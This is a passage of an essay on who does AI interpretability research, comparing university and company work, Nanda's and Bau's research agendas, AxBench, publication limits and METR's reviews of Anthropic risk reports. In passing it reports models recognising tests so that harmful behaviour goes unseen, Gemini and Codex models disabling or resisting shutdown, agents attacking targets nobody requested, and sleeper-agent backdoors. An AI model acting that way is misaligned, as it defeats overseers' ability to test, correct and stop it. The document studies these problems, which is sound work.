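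Many specialists were less impressed by the essay than other readers were. Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and thought Cammarata was too generous about what counts as a single meaning. Potts considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

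The first broad check on Goodfire's figures was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong 18 days after Goodfire's technical paper. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and across the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so explaining any one of its predictions could still take a lot of work.

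### Complaints about rediscovery

Arora and colleagues' experience was familiar to university researchers, who had complained for years that the newer community overlooked published work. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected some of these complaints from social media. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations as important, but objected that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi and others pointed to results they said weren't new.

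The dispute is not simply between universities and companies. Andy Zou, who led the paper that Belinkov criticised, was a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon. His team and Belinkov belonged to different research communities, with different conferences and reading lists. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relied on them would miss most of the older field's work.

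The history of activation patching supports the complaint. Nanda's widely read guide attributed the technique to Meng and colleagues, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had used it two years earlier. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic but classed the paper by Meng and colleagues, which relied on patching, as not mechanistic. Forgetting a method's known faults does wider harm than misplacing credit, because it wastes the whole field's time. By 2018 university researchers had found that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they later developed controls for this. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, inherit many of the same weaknesses.

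When someone asked online why AI safety researchers paid so little attention to academic interpretability, Nanda replied that he had rarely found it interesting or useful, though he hadn't read widely and was somewhat puzzled by this himself. He partly blamed publishing incentives. Working out a network's algorithm is slow and often produces a description with no benchmark score to report, which makes it hard to publish, so a responsible supervisor might steer a PhD student away from it. Nanda also thought that academics too often judged an explanation by whether people found it helpful, or fitted a model to elegant abstractions such as syntax trees without checking closely what the model was doing. He conceded that the academic work might be great and that "I'm just being a chauvinist" was also a coherent explanation.

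Some of Nanda's criticism was fair, but it doesn't describe Vig's and Geiger's groups. They changed activations and measured the effect, as Nanda wanted, and they worked mostly from universities. His point about incentives was stronger when he made it than it is now. He mentioned then that a few mechanistic papers had been submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR later accepted Cunningham's paper, and ICML, another leading conference, published Arora's in 2026.

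### Novelty and citations

It is easy to pick histories of single methods that favour one side, so large counts of papers are a useful check. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether their authors were all in universities, all in companies, or from both.

They measured novelty by what a paper cites. For every pair of journals or conferences in its references, they compared how often papers cite that pair together with how often this would happen by chance:

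z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Two big machine-learning conferences would have a high z because many papers cite both, while a machine-learning conference and a radiology journal would have a low or negative one. A paper counted as novel if the tenth of its pairs with the lowest z were rare enough. In 2020 the median novelty of university papers was 2.8 times that of company papers. The score has no natural unit, so this doesn't mean university papers were 2.8 times as original, but they still scored higher after Liang and colleagues controlled for subfield, team size, and the authors' seniority and citation records.

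Among papers from 2015, those written entirely by company researchers were 74% more likely than university papers to be in the most-cited 10% five years later. Company papers also tended to cite other company papers, while university researchers cited company and university papers more evenly. Liang and colleagues suspect that the citation advantage comes from companies' data, computing power and staff. Computing power may be only a small part of it, since Chen and colleagues found a weak link between computing capacity and citations.

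Mixed teams were the most likely to write highly cited papers. They were also larger and more senior, and when Liang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the mixed teams' lead over company teams in average citations shrank by more than a third. Their papers were also less novel than those of university teams. The papers tended to be more novel and less cited when the first and last authors, who usually lead a project, were both in universities, and less novel and more cited when both were in companies. So collaboration didn't generally combine the strengths of the two settings, and teams seem to have followed their leaders' habits.

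These results are weak evidence about interpretability. The data end in 2020, when mechanistic work had barely begun, and they cover only conferences, so updating them wouldn't be enough. Five of the nine first papers in the table above, including all four from AI companies, never appeared at a conference. Olah's group published in Distill, an online journal. When Distill stopped accepting papers, Anthropic's researchers put their work on their own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, partly because they wanted interactive articles.

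The novelty score also rewards distance between fields, which a paper can have without a new idea. One of Liang and colleagues' examples of a highly unusual paper applies an existing kind of neural network to chest X-rays. The paper on induction heads mostly cites other machine-learning research, so it would probably look conventional. Citations partly measure fame, and Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders was more famous than Cunningham's from the start.

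Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't account for researchers who move. Marks built circuits from features at Northeastern in 2024 and was running auditing games at Anthropic a year later. A count by employer would credit the first project to universities and the second to companies, though Marks led both.

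## Who should choose the research questions?

In December 2025 two of the field's best-known researchers gave opposite advice about what interpretability researchers should work on. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told them to pick problems that matter for AI safety and to check their progress on measurable tasks. David Bau of Northeastern told them to stay curious about questions with no present use. Their disagreement overlaps with the dispute over universities and companies, because a professor can usually pursue questions that a manager wouldn't fund. But Nanda was also addressing academics. When his team summarized its new approach, it called on researchers "both in industry and academia" to adopt it.

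### Two weeks to find a use

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, starts from a problem at Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour that its developers hadn't intended, the rate came out at 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and on prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the tests ran:

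h′ = h − c(h_test − h_real)

where h is the model's activations, h′ is the altered version and c sets the strength of the change. The bad behaviour came back, at a rate of about 8%. Years of work on reverse-engineering whole networks had contributed nothing to this, in Nanda's blunt telling. What worked was a subtraction.

Nanda's team acknowledges that the difference between the two kinds of prompt might contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the bad behaviour rather than uncover it. They don't think this happened, but ruling it out requires knowing what the subtracted direction represents, which is the sort of question that slower research tries to answer.

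The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also pushed Nanda towards useful problems. They spent the first half of 2024 trying to get the autoencoders to reconstruct activations more accurately. The scores improved, but Nanda says he learned little because nobody knew what a given score was good for. The team learned more once they tried the autoencoders on tasks where they could tell success from failure. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but probes and steering did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

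The team now starts with a goal, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested, and looks for a "proxy task". This is something they can do with today's models that would count as progress towards the goal, even if it is as modest as predicting how a particular change inside the model will alter its behaviour. Researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that confirms they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they should change approach or drop the project. A companion post from Google DeepMind adds that interpretability is good at finding the main causes of a behaviour and bad at explaining it completely. The team therefore prefers problems such as working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, and does not try to prove that a model is safe.

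Sometimes this means not looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was treating the shutdown and its unfinished maths problems as conflicting orders. They added an instruction that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with such an instruction. Nanda's team couldn't investigate, because OpenAI's models are closed to Google too.

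Some of this advice suits universities well, because it favours cheap methods and a large open reasoning model is a good subject. But the team is wary of toy models and tiny language models such as the smallest GPT-2, whose quirks may not generalise, and it holds projects on them to a higher standard. University groups can most easily afford these small models, and several of the field's main ideas came from work on models of about that size.

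### Pointing the telescope at the sky

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Nanda with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles, which Bau treats as pragmatic research at its best because spectacles let people with failing sight work for many more years. In 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo, a professor of mathematics, heard about it the next year, built his own and soon raised the magnification from three times to twenty. The Venetian Senate saw the military value of spotting ships early and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed his spyglass at the sky, for no military purpose, and found moons around Jupiter.

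Bau thinks neural networks put researchers in a similar position. Until now the human mind was the only clear example of rational thought, and nobody could take it apart. An AI model is a second example, and researchers can inspect every calculation in it. Philosophical questions about what belief or meaning consists of might become experimental. Bau's lab sorts its work into three kinds. The first, which is closest to Nanda's programme, looks for gaps between what a model outputs and what it represents internally, such as signs of deception. The second tries to help people understand more of the world when AI does much of the thinking, for example by teaching them things that only an AI has learned. Bau considers this kind the most important and the most neglected. The third is scientific, and Bau uses the Galileo story to defend it.

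A reader objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, since he had spent years on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would bear on them. Bau agreed and edited the post to mention Galileo's interest in Copernicus. This brings Bau closer to Nanda, because both now want curiosity with some purpose behind it. Galileo might even have met the two-week deadline. In January 1610 he took about a week to work out that the points of light near Jupiter were moons, and he could check the idea by watching where they went next. But he couldn't have named a use for the discovery. Nanda's rules require a finding to be true and to help with a goal that someone chose in advance, and Bau disagrees with the second requirement.

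One famous success is weak evidence for a research policy, because nobody tells stories about undirected work that found nothing. Nanda's team accepts that undirected work may produce the most important discoveries and that some of the field should do it, but thinks too many people already do it because researchers enjoy it. The team also admits that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the next researcher to join the field should do, and nobody has good figures on what current researchers are doing.

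The two sides don't correspond neatly to universities and companies either. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the attempt to understand networks completely. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to finding a bug by having a program print messages, which give a few clues at a time, whereas a debugger would show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also thinks future AI will differ a lot from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Gao cites OpenAI's work on networks trained to have few connections as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explaining a simple behaviour needed a circuit with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In the new networks, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviour of similar complexity. However, researchers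 have to train these networks from scratch, and Gao concedes that full understanding of ordinary ones may be impossible.

Others want neither programme in its present form. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that judging work by scores on chosen tasks crowds out understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both Nanda and Gao by proposing to train AI assistants that predict a model's behaviour from its activations and report what they have learned in a form people can check. These assistants would improve with more data and computing power, so if this approach prevails, budget will matter more than the choice of question, and companies will have the advantage.

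### Questions that companies wouldn't fund

Academics in machine learning often hear from people in companies that their methods don't matter at the largest scale. Raffel (2026) wrote *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* as a reply for students discouraged by this complaint. Raffel argues that most people who build or study models work at small scales, so a method that helps there helps many people, and that the complaint assumes research is useful only if a company can use it. Much of the work in Raffel's lab started from the opposite aim. One project tried to let scattered communities build powerful models together without a large company, and a former colleague at Google called it an ideal academic project because no large company would do it. Raffel's more recent work on the risks of AI is often "directionally opposed to industry".

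Interpretability has questions of this kind, although Raffel wasn't writing about that field in particular. Bau cites a 2025 project by Rager and colleagues on finding the topics a language model has been trained to avoid. A company that had censored its own model would have little reason to commission such a project. Companies do publish embarrassing findings about their models, as Anthropic did with the false declaration about the macro, but they decide which investigations to start.

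This is not a direct objection to Nanda, who wants academics to work on safety, not on Google's products. Raffel now works on risks too. If companies and the public both benefit from a safer model, researchers following Nanda's programme may often choose the same problems as those following Raffel's. Their choices differ when an answer would hurt the company, for example by showing that it should withdraw a model.

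In 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford advised the field to depend less on safety, partly because interpretability had no success story in safety that could win over sceptics. Potts, who was writing for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, also recommended deeper theory, analyses of things people care about, and more cases in which interpretability improves a model. As older examples of such improvements, Potts cited Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a method for explaining an image classifier's decisions to build a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model.

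Potts agrees with Nanda that researchers need visible results, but disagrees about which results to aim for. A company would pay for better models, so this part of the advice fits oddly in a defence of universities. Potts also wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic", with careful theory alongside wild experiments, and lists subjects that people once considered useless, including number theory before modern encryption. That list is little help to a funder, because it leaves out the subjects that stayed useless. The case for spreading the work over several aims is better, because interpretability would then survive if its safety applications disappointed people.

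### Freedom as part of the pay

Economists have traditionally argued for paying universities to do basic research because companies can't keep most of the benefits and so invest too little in it. That explains a subsidy, but a government could pay it to companies instead. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) offered a different reason for having universities, based on who controls the work.

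In their model, a product needs several stages of research, and it's worth V if every stage succeeds and nothing otherwise. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical path, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative path, which doesn't advance the product. Scientists find out which path they prefer only after they have started, and they prefer the practical one with probability α. A scientist who is made to follow the path they don't prefer loses z in satisfaction.

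A university promises to let them choose and can hire them for a basic wage R. A company can't make that promise credibly, because once the work is under way its managers will always want the practical path. Scientists know this and ask for an extra (1 − α)z, which is the chance that they will dislike the work times how much they will dislike it. For the last stage, the expected payoffs are

company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

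university: αpV − R

For earlier stages, the formulas are the same except that V becomes the value of reaching the next stage.

In a made-up example, a project has two stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and a final value of 100. Scientists who are free to choose take the practical path 60% of the time and accept a wage of 5. Companies have to add 8 to make up for the loss of freedom (so z is 20), which brings the wage to 13. The last stage is worth 0.5 × 100 − 13 = 37 in a company and 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 25 in a university, so it is better done in the company. Success in the earlier stage therefore leads to something worth 37, not 100. At that lower value, keeping everyone on the practical path no longer justifies the higher wage. The earlier stage is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 37 − 5 = 6.1 in a university and 0.5 × 37 − 13 = 5.5 in a company, so the university is slightly better.

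Aghion and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever it's best to use both settings, the university should come first and the company second. They also show that a project with enough stages is never worth starting if companies have to do all of it, because the chance of finishing shrinks towards zero as stages are added, but wages don't.

They assume that p is the same in both settings, but that's doubtful for interpretability. A company researcher who can search Claude's training data, or ask the person who trained it, may be more likely than a university researcher to solve the same problem. Suppose the company's chance of success rises to 0.55 at each stage and the university's stays at 0.5.

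| Stage and company's chance of success | Company | University | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage, 0.50 | 37 | 25 | company |
| Earlier stage, 0.50 | 5.5 | 6.1 | university |
| Last stage, 0.55 | 42 | 25 | company |
| Earlier stage, 0.55 | 10.1 | 7.6 | company |

Both stages now belong in the company. With these numbers, anything above about 51% moves the earlier stage there, so a small advantage in access can outweigh the whole benefit of cheaper, freer scientists. Other numbers would favor universities more, but the example shows why we can't judge the value of academic freedom separately from access to models.

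The size of the pay premium also matters. It is 160% of the basic wage in the example, but Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which Aghion and colleagues rely on, found differences of roughly 20–30%. In their model, a stage can be both worth doing and better done in a university only if αz is greater than R. With a premium of 25%, that requires free scientists to choose the practical path more than 80% of the time. Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Some scientists wouldn't work for a company at any wage, so only a university can hire them. The model also leaves out the cost of the managers who direct the research.

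An extension of the model is closer to Bau's idea. Suppose a scientist who leaves the practical path has a one-in-ten chance of opening a new line of research worth W. University scientists leave it 40% of the time, which adds 0.4 × 0.1 × W to the university's total. When the company has better access, it leads by 2.5 in the earlier stage, so W must exceed 62.5 for the university to be the better place for that stage. That's a lot for a project with a final value of 100, but not for a discovery on the scale of Galileo's. Aghion and colleagues assume that companies never develop such lines, because they are too far from paying off to be worth pursuing at company wages.

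### Companies that grant freedom, and funders that direct

Interpretability departs from the model in several ways. Most obviously, some company researchers have a great deal of freedom. Nanda's team says that Google largely leaves it alone and that the team itself decided to change direction. According to Nanda's team, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic usually takes an interesting behaviour, tries things until it understands what is going on, and only then checks the result on a practical task. Gao can defend research with no near-term product while working at OpenAI.

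In a variant of Aghion and colleagues' model, managers have to put in effort to learn enough about a project to direct it, and they put in more as the payoff gets closer. So a company gives its scientists freedom early on and takes it back later. From outside, the changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic look a bit like this, since both teams moved to near-term problems once their tools became useful for audits. But the researchers seem to have wanted the move for safety reasons, and the model leaves out scientists who give up a question they enjoy because they think another is more urgent.

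University researchers are also less free than the model supposes. A professor needs grants for students and computing time, and the same few funders recur in this field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the word "mechanistic" spread partly because funders would pay for it, which is a small example of funding influencing academics. Aghion and colleagues think mild incentives can help in early research, because they redirect only the scientists who slightly prefer the other path. Strong incentives remove the reason for using a university. By that standard, a grant for any good work on how models represent knowledge is probably harmless, while a grant for a specified safety tool in 12 months pays for work that a company could do better.

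The most serious mismatch is in V. Aghion and colleagues deliberately set aside the old argument that companies can't capture the full value of research, but that argument is hard to ignore for safety research. If a method prevents a disaster, most of the benefit goes to people who never paid the company anything. Suppose the method in the example is still worth 100 to the public but would earn the company only 40. At the original success rate, the last stage is worth 7 to the company and the earlier stage is worth −9.5, so a company interested only in profit would not start.

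Companies do fund this work. Amodei planned to sell interpretability to industries whose customers need explanations for decisions, and some companies' leaders care about safety for reasons other than profit. In April 2026, Bau praised Anthropic for holding back its Mythos model when it could have made money from it, but he expected investors and the national security establishment to push for its release. Public funding of university research at least doesn't depend on how a company's leaders respond to that pressure.

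### If there isn't much time

The argument for prioritizing urgent questions depends on forecasts of powerful AI and reliable interpretability. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), but thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those figures, the tool would come three to nine years after the systems it was meant to examine. Anthropic tried to close this gap by setting a goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. On this view, a ten-year university project would produce its answer after the most dangerous decisions had been made.

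Amodei's forecast for AI has held up fairly well since then. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that the country of geniuses was likely if the trend continued for "only a year or two longer". That points to 2027 or 2028, slightly later than his earliest dates. Interpretability has improved too, but the 2027 goal still looks distant, with at most about a year left.

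Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, describes Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" as a real reversal on slowing down. Ball gives two reasons for the change: AI systems had begun helping to build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei also wrote that studying the risks of 2023's models had been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. If he is right, some patient research on early models was bound to be wasted, and Nanda has a point that many important questions became testable only recently.

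A deadline reduces the value of slow research without removing it. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that powerful AI is more than ten years away should halve the value of a ten-year project that would be useless if it finished after powerful AI arrived. That project could still be worth more than a quick one with a third of its potential. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should usually prefer the quick one. Slow research also keeps some of its value after a powerful system arrives. Amodei himself says that the race isn't all-or-nothing and that each advance helps. In the post *One Unthinkable Thought*, Bau (2026) rejects the idea that advanced AI must be as far beyond people as people are beyond monkeys, and warns that believing it teaches people to hand over their choices. If people can still understand such systems, basic research will remain useful after the systems exist.

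AI might also speed up the research. One reader of Gao's post suggested judging an approach by where ten years of effort could take it, perhaps with a lot of AI labour added. Google DeepMind's companion post recommends learning to automate interpretability now, in case AI research speeds up sharply. A question that would take a university group a decade could then take much less time, provided somebody had already worked out what to ask. This helps universities only if they can get the AI labour, and AI companies get access to the strongest models first.

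The other way to gain time is to slow AI down. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports that Amodei wants the world to be able to do this deliberately so that safety research can catch up. But his company, Anthropic, was helping to shorten the time available. A critic's list in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes heavy spending on computing power to speed up AI research and the claim that Claude led 26% of AI development tasks. No AI company alone can decide how much time is left, since each is racing the others, but these companies have far more influence over it than any professor does. It would be strange to let them choose the research questions too because their own progress had left no time for questions chosen by others.

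Urgency is a good reason for a large share of the field, including university groups using open models, to work on problems that matter in the next year or two, but a weaker reason for every university group to do so. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams have already moved to such problems and have better access than a university can offer, so one more academic group would often add little. That group could instead study something neither company has time for, such as whether a direction like the one Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 represents only being tested.

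## Which setting makes the work more open and easier to check?

Suppose a university group takes up that question about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The group can read how Anthropic found the direction and subtracted it, and can try the same method on Llama or Qwen, but it can't repeat the experiment on Sonnet 4.5. If it gets a different result on those models, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company made a mistake or the models differ.

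"Open" research can mean that the researchers published their results, released their code and data, used a model on which other people can rerun the experiment, or reported what failed. A team can do well at one of these and badly at another. Anthropic's interpretability papers are free, long and unusually detailed, but outsiders can't rerun the experiments on Claude. A university paper on Llama may be easy to rerun and still leave out experiments that didn't work.

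### Getting permission to publish

A professor can usually post a finding online right away without asking the university. Most then submit it to a conference, where a few anonymous reviewers advise on whether to accept it. Company researchers need their employer's approval to publish, and many of them don't then submit their work for peer review. Anthropic's team mostly publishes on its own website, and Google DeepMind's often uses the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers.

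Papers that skip journals sometimes still get outside criticism. When Anthropic published its work on superposition in 2022, it invited outside researchers to comment and printed their comments with the paper. Some of them, including Neel Nanda, then working independently, had reproduced parts of the results. Few conference reviewers check a paper so thoroughly. But Anthropic chose the commenters, and they could rebuild the networks only because the networks were tiny.

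Approval to publish has become harder to get at some companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish a paper. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals, and had blocked another about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security weaknesses.

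WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish economic research with unwelcome findings about AI's effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI, had told colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

Both stories rely heavily on unnamed staff, and neither was about interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a long account of its own failures about a week before the Financial Times story. But companies may start withholding interpretability work too. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to make it a "unique advantage" over competitors, and a company has an obvious reason to keep such an advantage to itself. So far, Anthropic has still made a good deal of its interpretability work public.

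### Rerunning the experiment

Whether outsiders can check a finding depends more on which model was studied than on who employs the researchers. Anthropic's 2026 study of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is about as easy to check as a university paper on the same model. Outsiders tested Goodfire's figures for a Qwen model within three weeks, but nobody outside Anthropic can test its explanation of Claude's Russian answers.

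Companies can pay engineers to maintain the code they release, whereas a student's code may stop working soon after the student graduates. But releasing the code for a method doesn't let outsiders check what a company reported about a closed model. If they find that Anthropic's description tool works badly on an open Qwen model, Anthropic can reply, perhaps correctly, that it works better on a larger model.

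University researchers have more freedom to share their work, but they don't always use it. Some, for example, have left failed runs out of their GPU counts, which made it look as if repeating their work would take less compute than it did. Still, when a university group uses an open model and posts its data, sceptics can test the result without asking permission.

### AxBench

By January 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In most papers, researchers judged them by how well they rebuilt activations or how sensible their features looked. That month, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, released AxBench, which compares ways of finding and controlling concepts inside a language model. They wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders did these jobs better than simpler methods.

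The study used 500 concepts from the feature labels of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for two of its open Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. A language model wrote passages with and without each concept, and the first task was to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a passage containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gets 0.5.

The second task was steering. The Gemma model had to answer ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed it towards a concept. Another language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

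3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

with a score of 0 if any of the grades is 0. An answer graded 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. An answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" forty times gets nothing, however strongly it expresses the concept. These were the averages over two layers in each model:

| Method | Detecting the concept (best possible 1) | Steering (best possible 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in plain words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
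| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The autoencoders scored poorly, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to them. The two methods in the middle rows were trained on labelled examples of each concept, while autoencoders find features without such examples. Their features are also labelled using automated descriptions, which may be wrong. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose above 0.9, though steering didn't improve.

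Later in 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found part of the reason. Many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. By choosing features that affect the output, they made steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to the performance of methods that learn from labels. AxBench had correctly shown that the usual way of picking features worked badly, but it underestimated what the features could do.

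The Stanford group invented ReFT-r1, so they too were comparing their own method with other people's. But a rival group could take the same models and autoencoders and look for something the Stanford group had missed. Both the comparison and any such check depended on Google DeepMind having released its autoencoders. Anthropic never released the ones it trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and no outside group has tested them in a comparable way.

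### Whose failures get reported

Google DeepMind published negative results of its own on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, two months after AxBench. Nanda's team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team said it would put less work into sparse autoencoders and explained why, which probably saved some students a year of research.

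A university group might have found this harder to publish. Conference reviewers like new methods that beat old ones, and a paper reporting that a popular method lost to a simple one has to be very thorough to be accepted. Language researchers set up a separate workshop for negative results in 2020 because so few appeared elsewhere. Company researchers are on salary and can publish on their team's blog, so they don't need a conference to accept their work and can report a failure in the week they decide to stop.

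But Google doesn't sell sparse autoencoders. It does sell Gemini, which was the subject of the paper that Google DeepMind stopped, according to the Financial Times. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it has published cases of Claude deceiving people or breaking instructions, but readers can't tell how many similar cases it left out.

### Explaining a product that one sells

*Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, by Moller, opens with the "Try Claude" button at the top of Anthropic's post on "emotion concepts". The post describes patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent feelings such as fear and desperation and that influence what the model does. Moller accepts that the finding may be scientifically meaningful and doesn't accuse Anthropic of making anything up, but worries about emphasis, tone and the choice of questions. In Moller's view, a paper of this kind argues that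 the researchers have found a mechanism, and also suggests that the system can be understood and controlled and that the company is the right one to do it.

Moller sees the same thing in a sequence of Anthropic papers on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that survives safety training. The first paper showed that tests from outside could miss the behaviour, and later papers presented probes that could detect it, which made people with access to a model's internals look indispensable. Moller concedes that research programmes normally develop this way. That weakens the example, because honest researchers would have published the same papers in the same order. Moller has an interest here too, since the essay ends by inviting readers to subscribe to a new publication about who explains AI.

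A stronger reason for concern is that an outsider who reads that an audit found no sign of deception can't know how often the company looked, or what it changed each time. This matters because of how Amodei says audits should work. He compares interpretability to a hidden exam. If a company trains a model on what the tools find, the model may learn to look good when the tools are used on it, and they stop being an independent check. He therefore advises companies to be very reluctant to do this. He also advises them to limit how often they use the results to adjust training within one run, because doing so too often leaks information too, though more slowly. Amodei wants the law to make companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release, which would help if somebody could check the disclosures. In 2025 he thought it was too early to require particular tests.

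### What METR saw

The best evidence on how a company's public account compares with its private one comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Its staff have read unpublished material from Anthropic and then told the public, within limits, what difference it made. They were assessing the risk of catastrophe, a much broader subject than interpretability, but a reader of an audit of Claude's internals has much the same problem of not being able to see what the company left unpublished.

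Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August with some material removed, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. According to the report, the models probably can't do much harm covertly, and they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The second claim is based partly on tests of the models' alignment. If a model did try something harmful, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report also lists ways this argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

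Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion about the risk as of July 2026 was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

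The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could have agreed with METR that the risk was low and still have trusted the monitoring too much. That matters because models keep getting more capable. If July's models were safe mostly because they couldn't do serious damage, safety will depend on the monitoring once a later model can.

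Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they hadn't inspected the models or the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. To its credit, it did neither, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because the reviews that get published may be the ones the company found acceptable.

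There had been critical reviews before this one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at very low but not quite negligible. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Most university departments have never given a critic that much attention, though they don't usually claim that their work won't cause a catastrophe.

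Redaction caused more trouble in November. Four METR researchers spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and staff interviews. They sent the company a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some redactions would have revealed what they covered.

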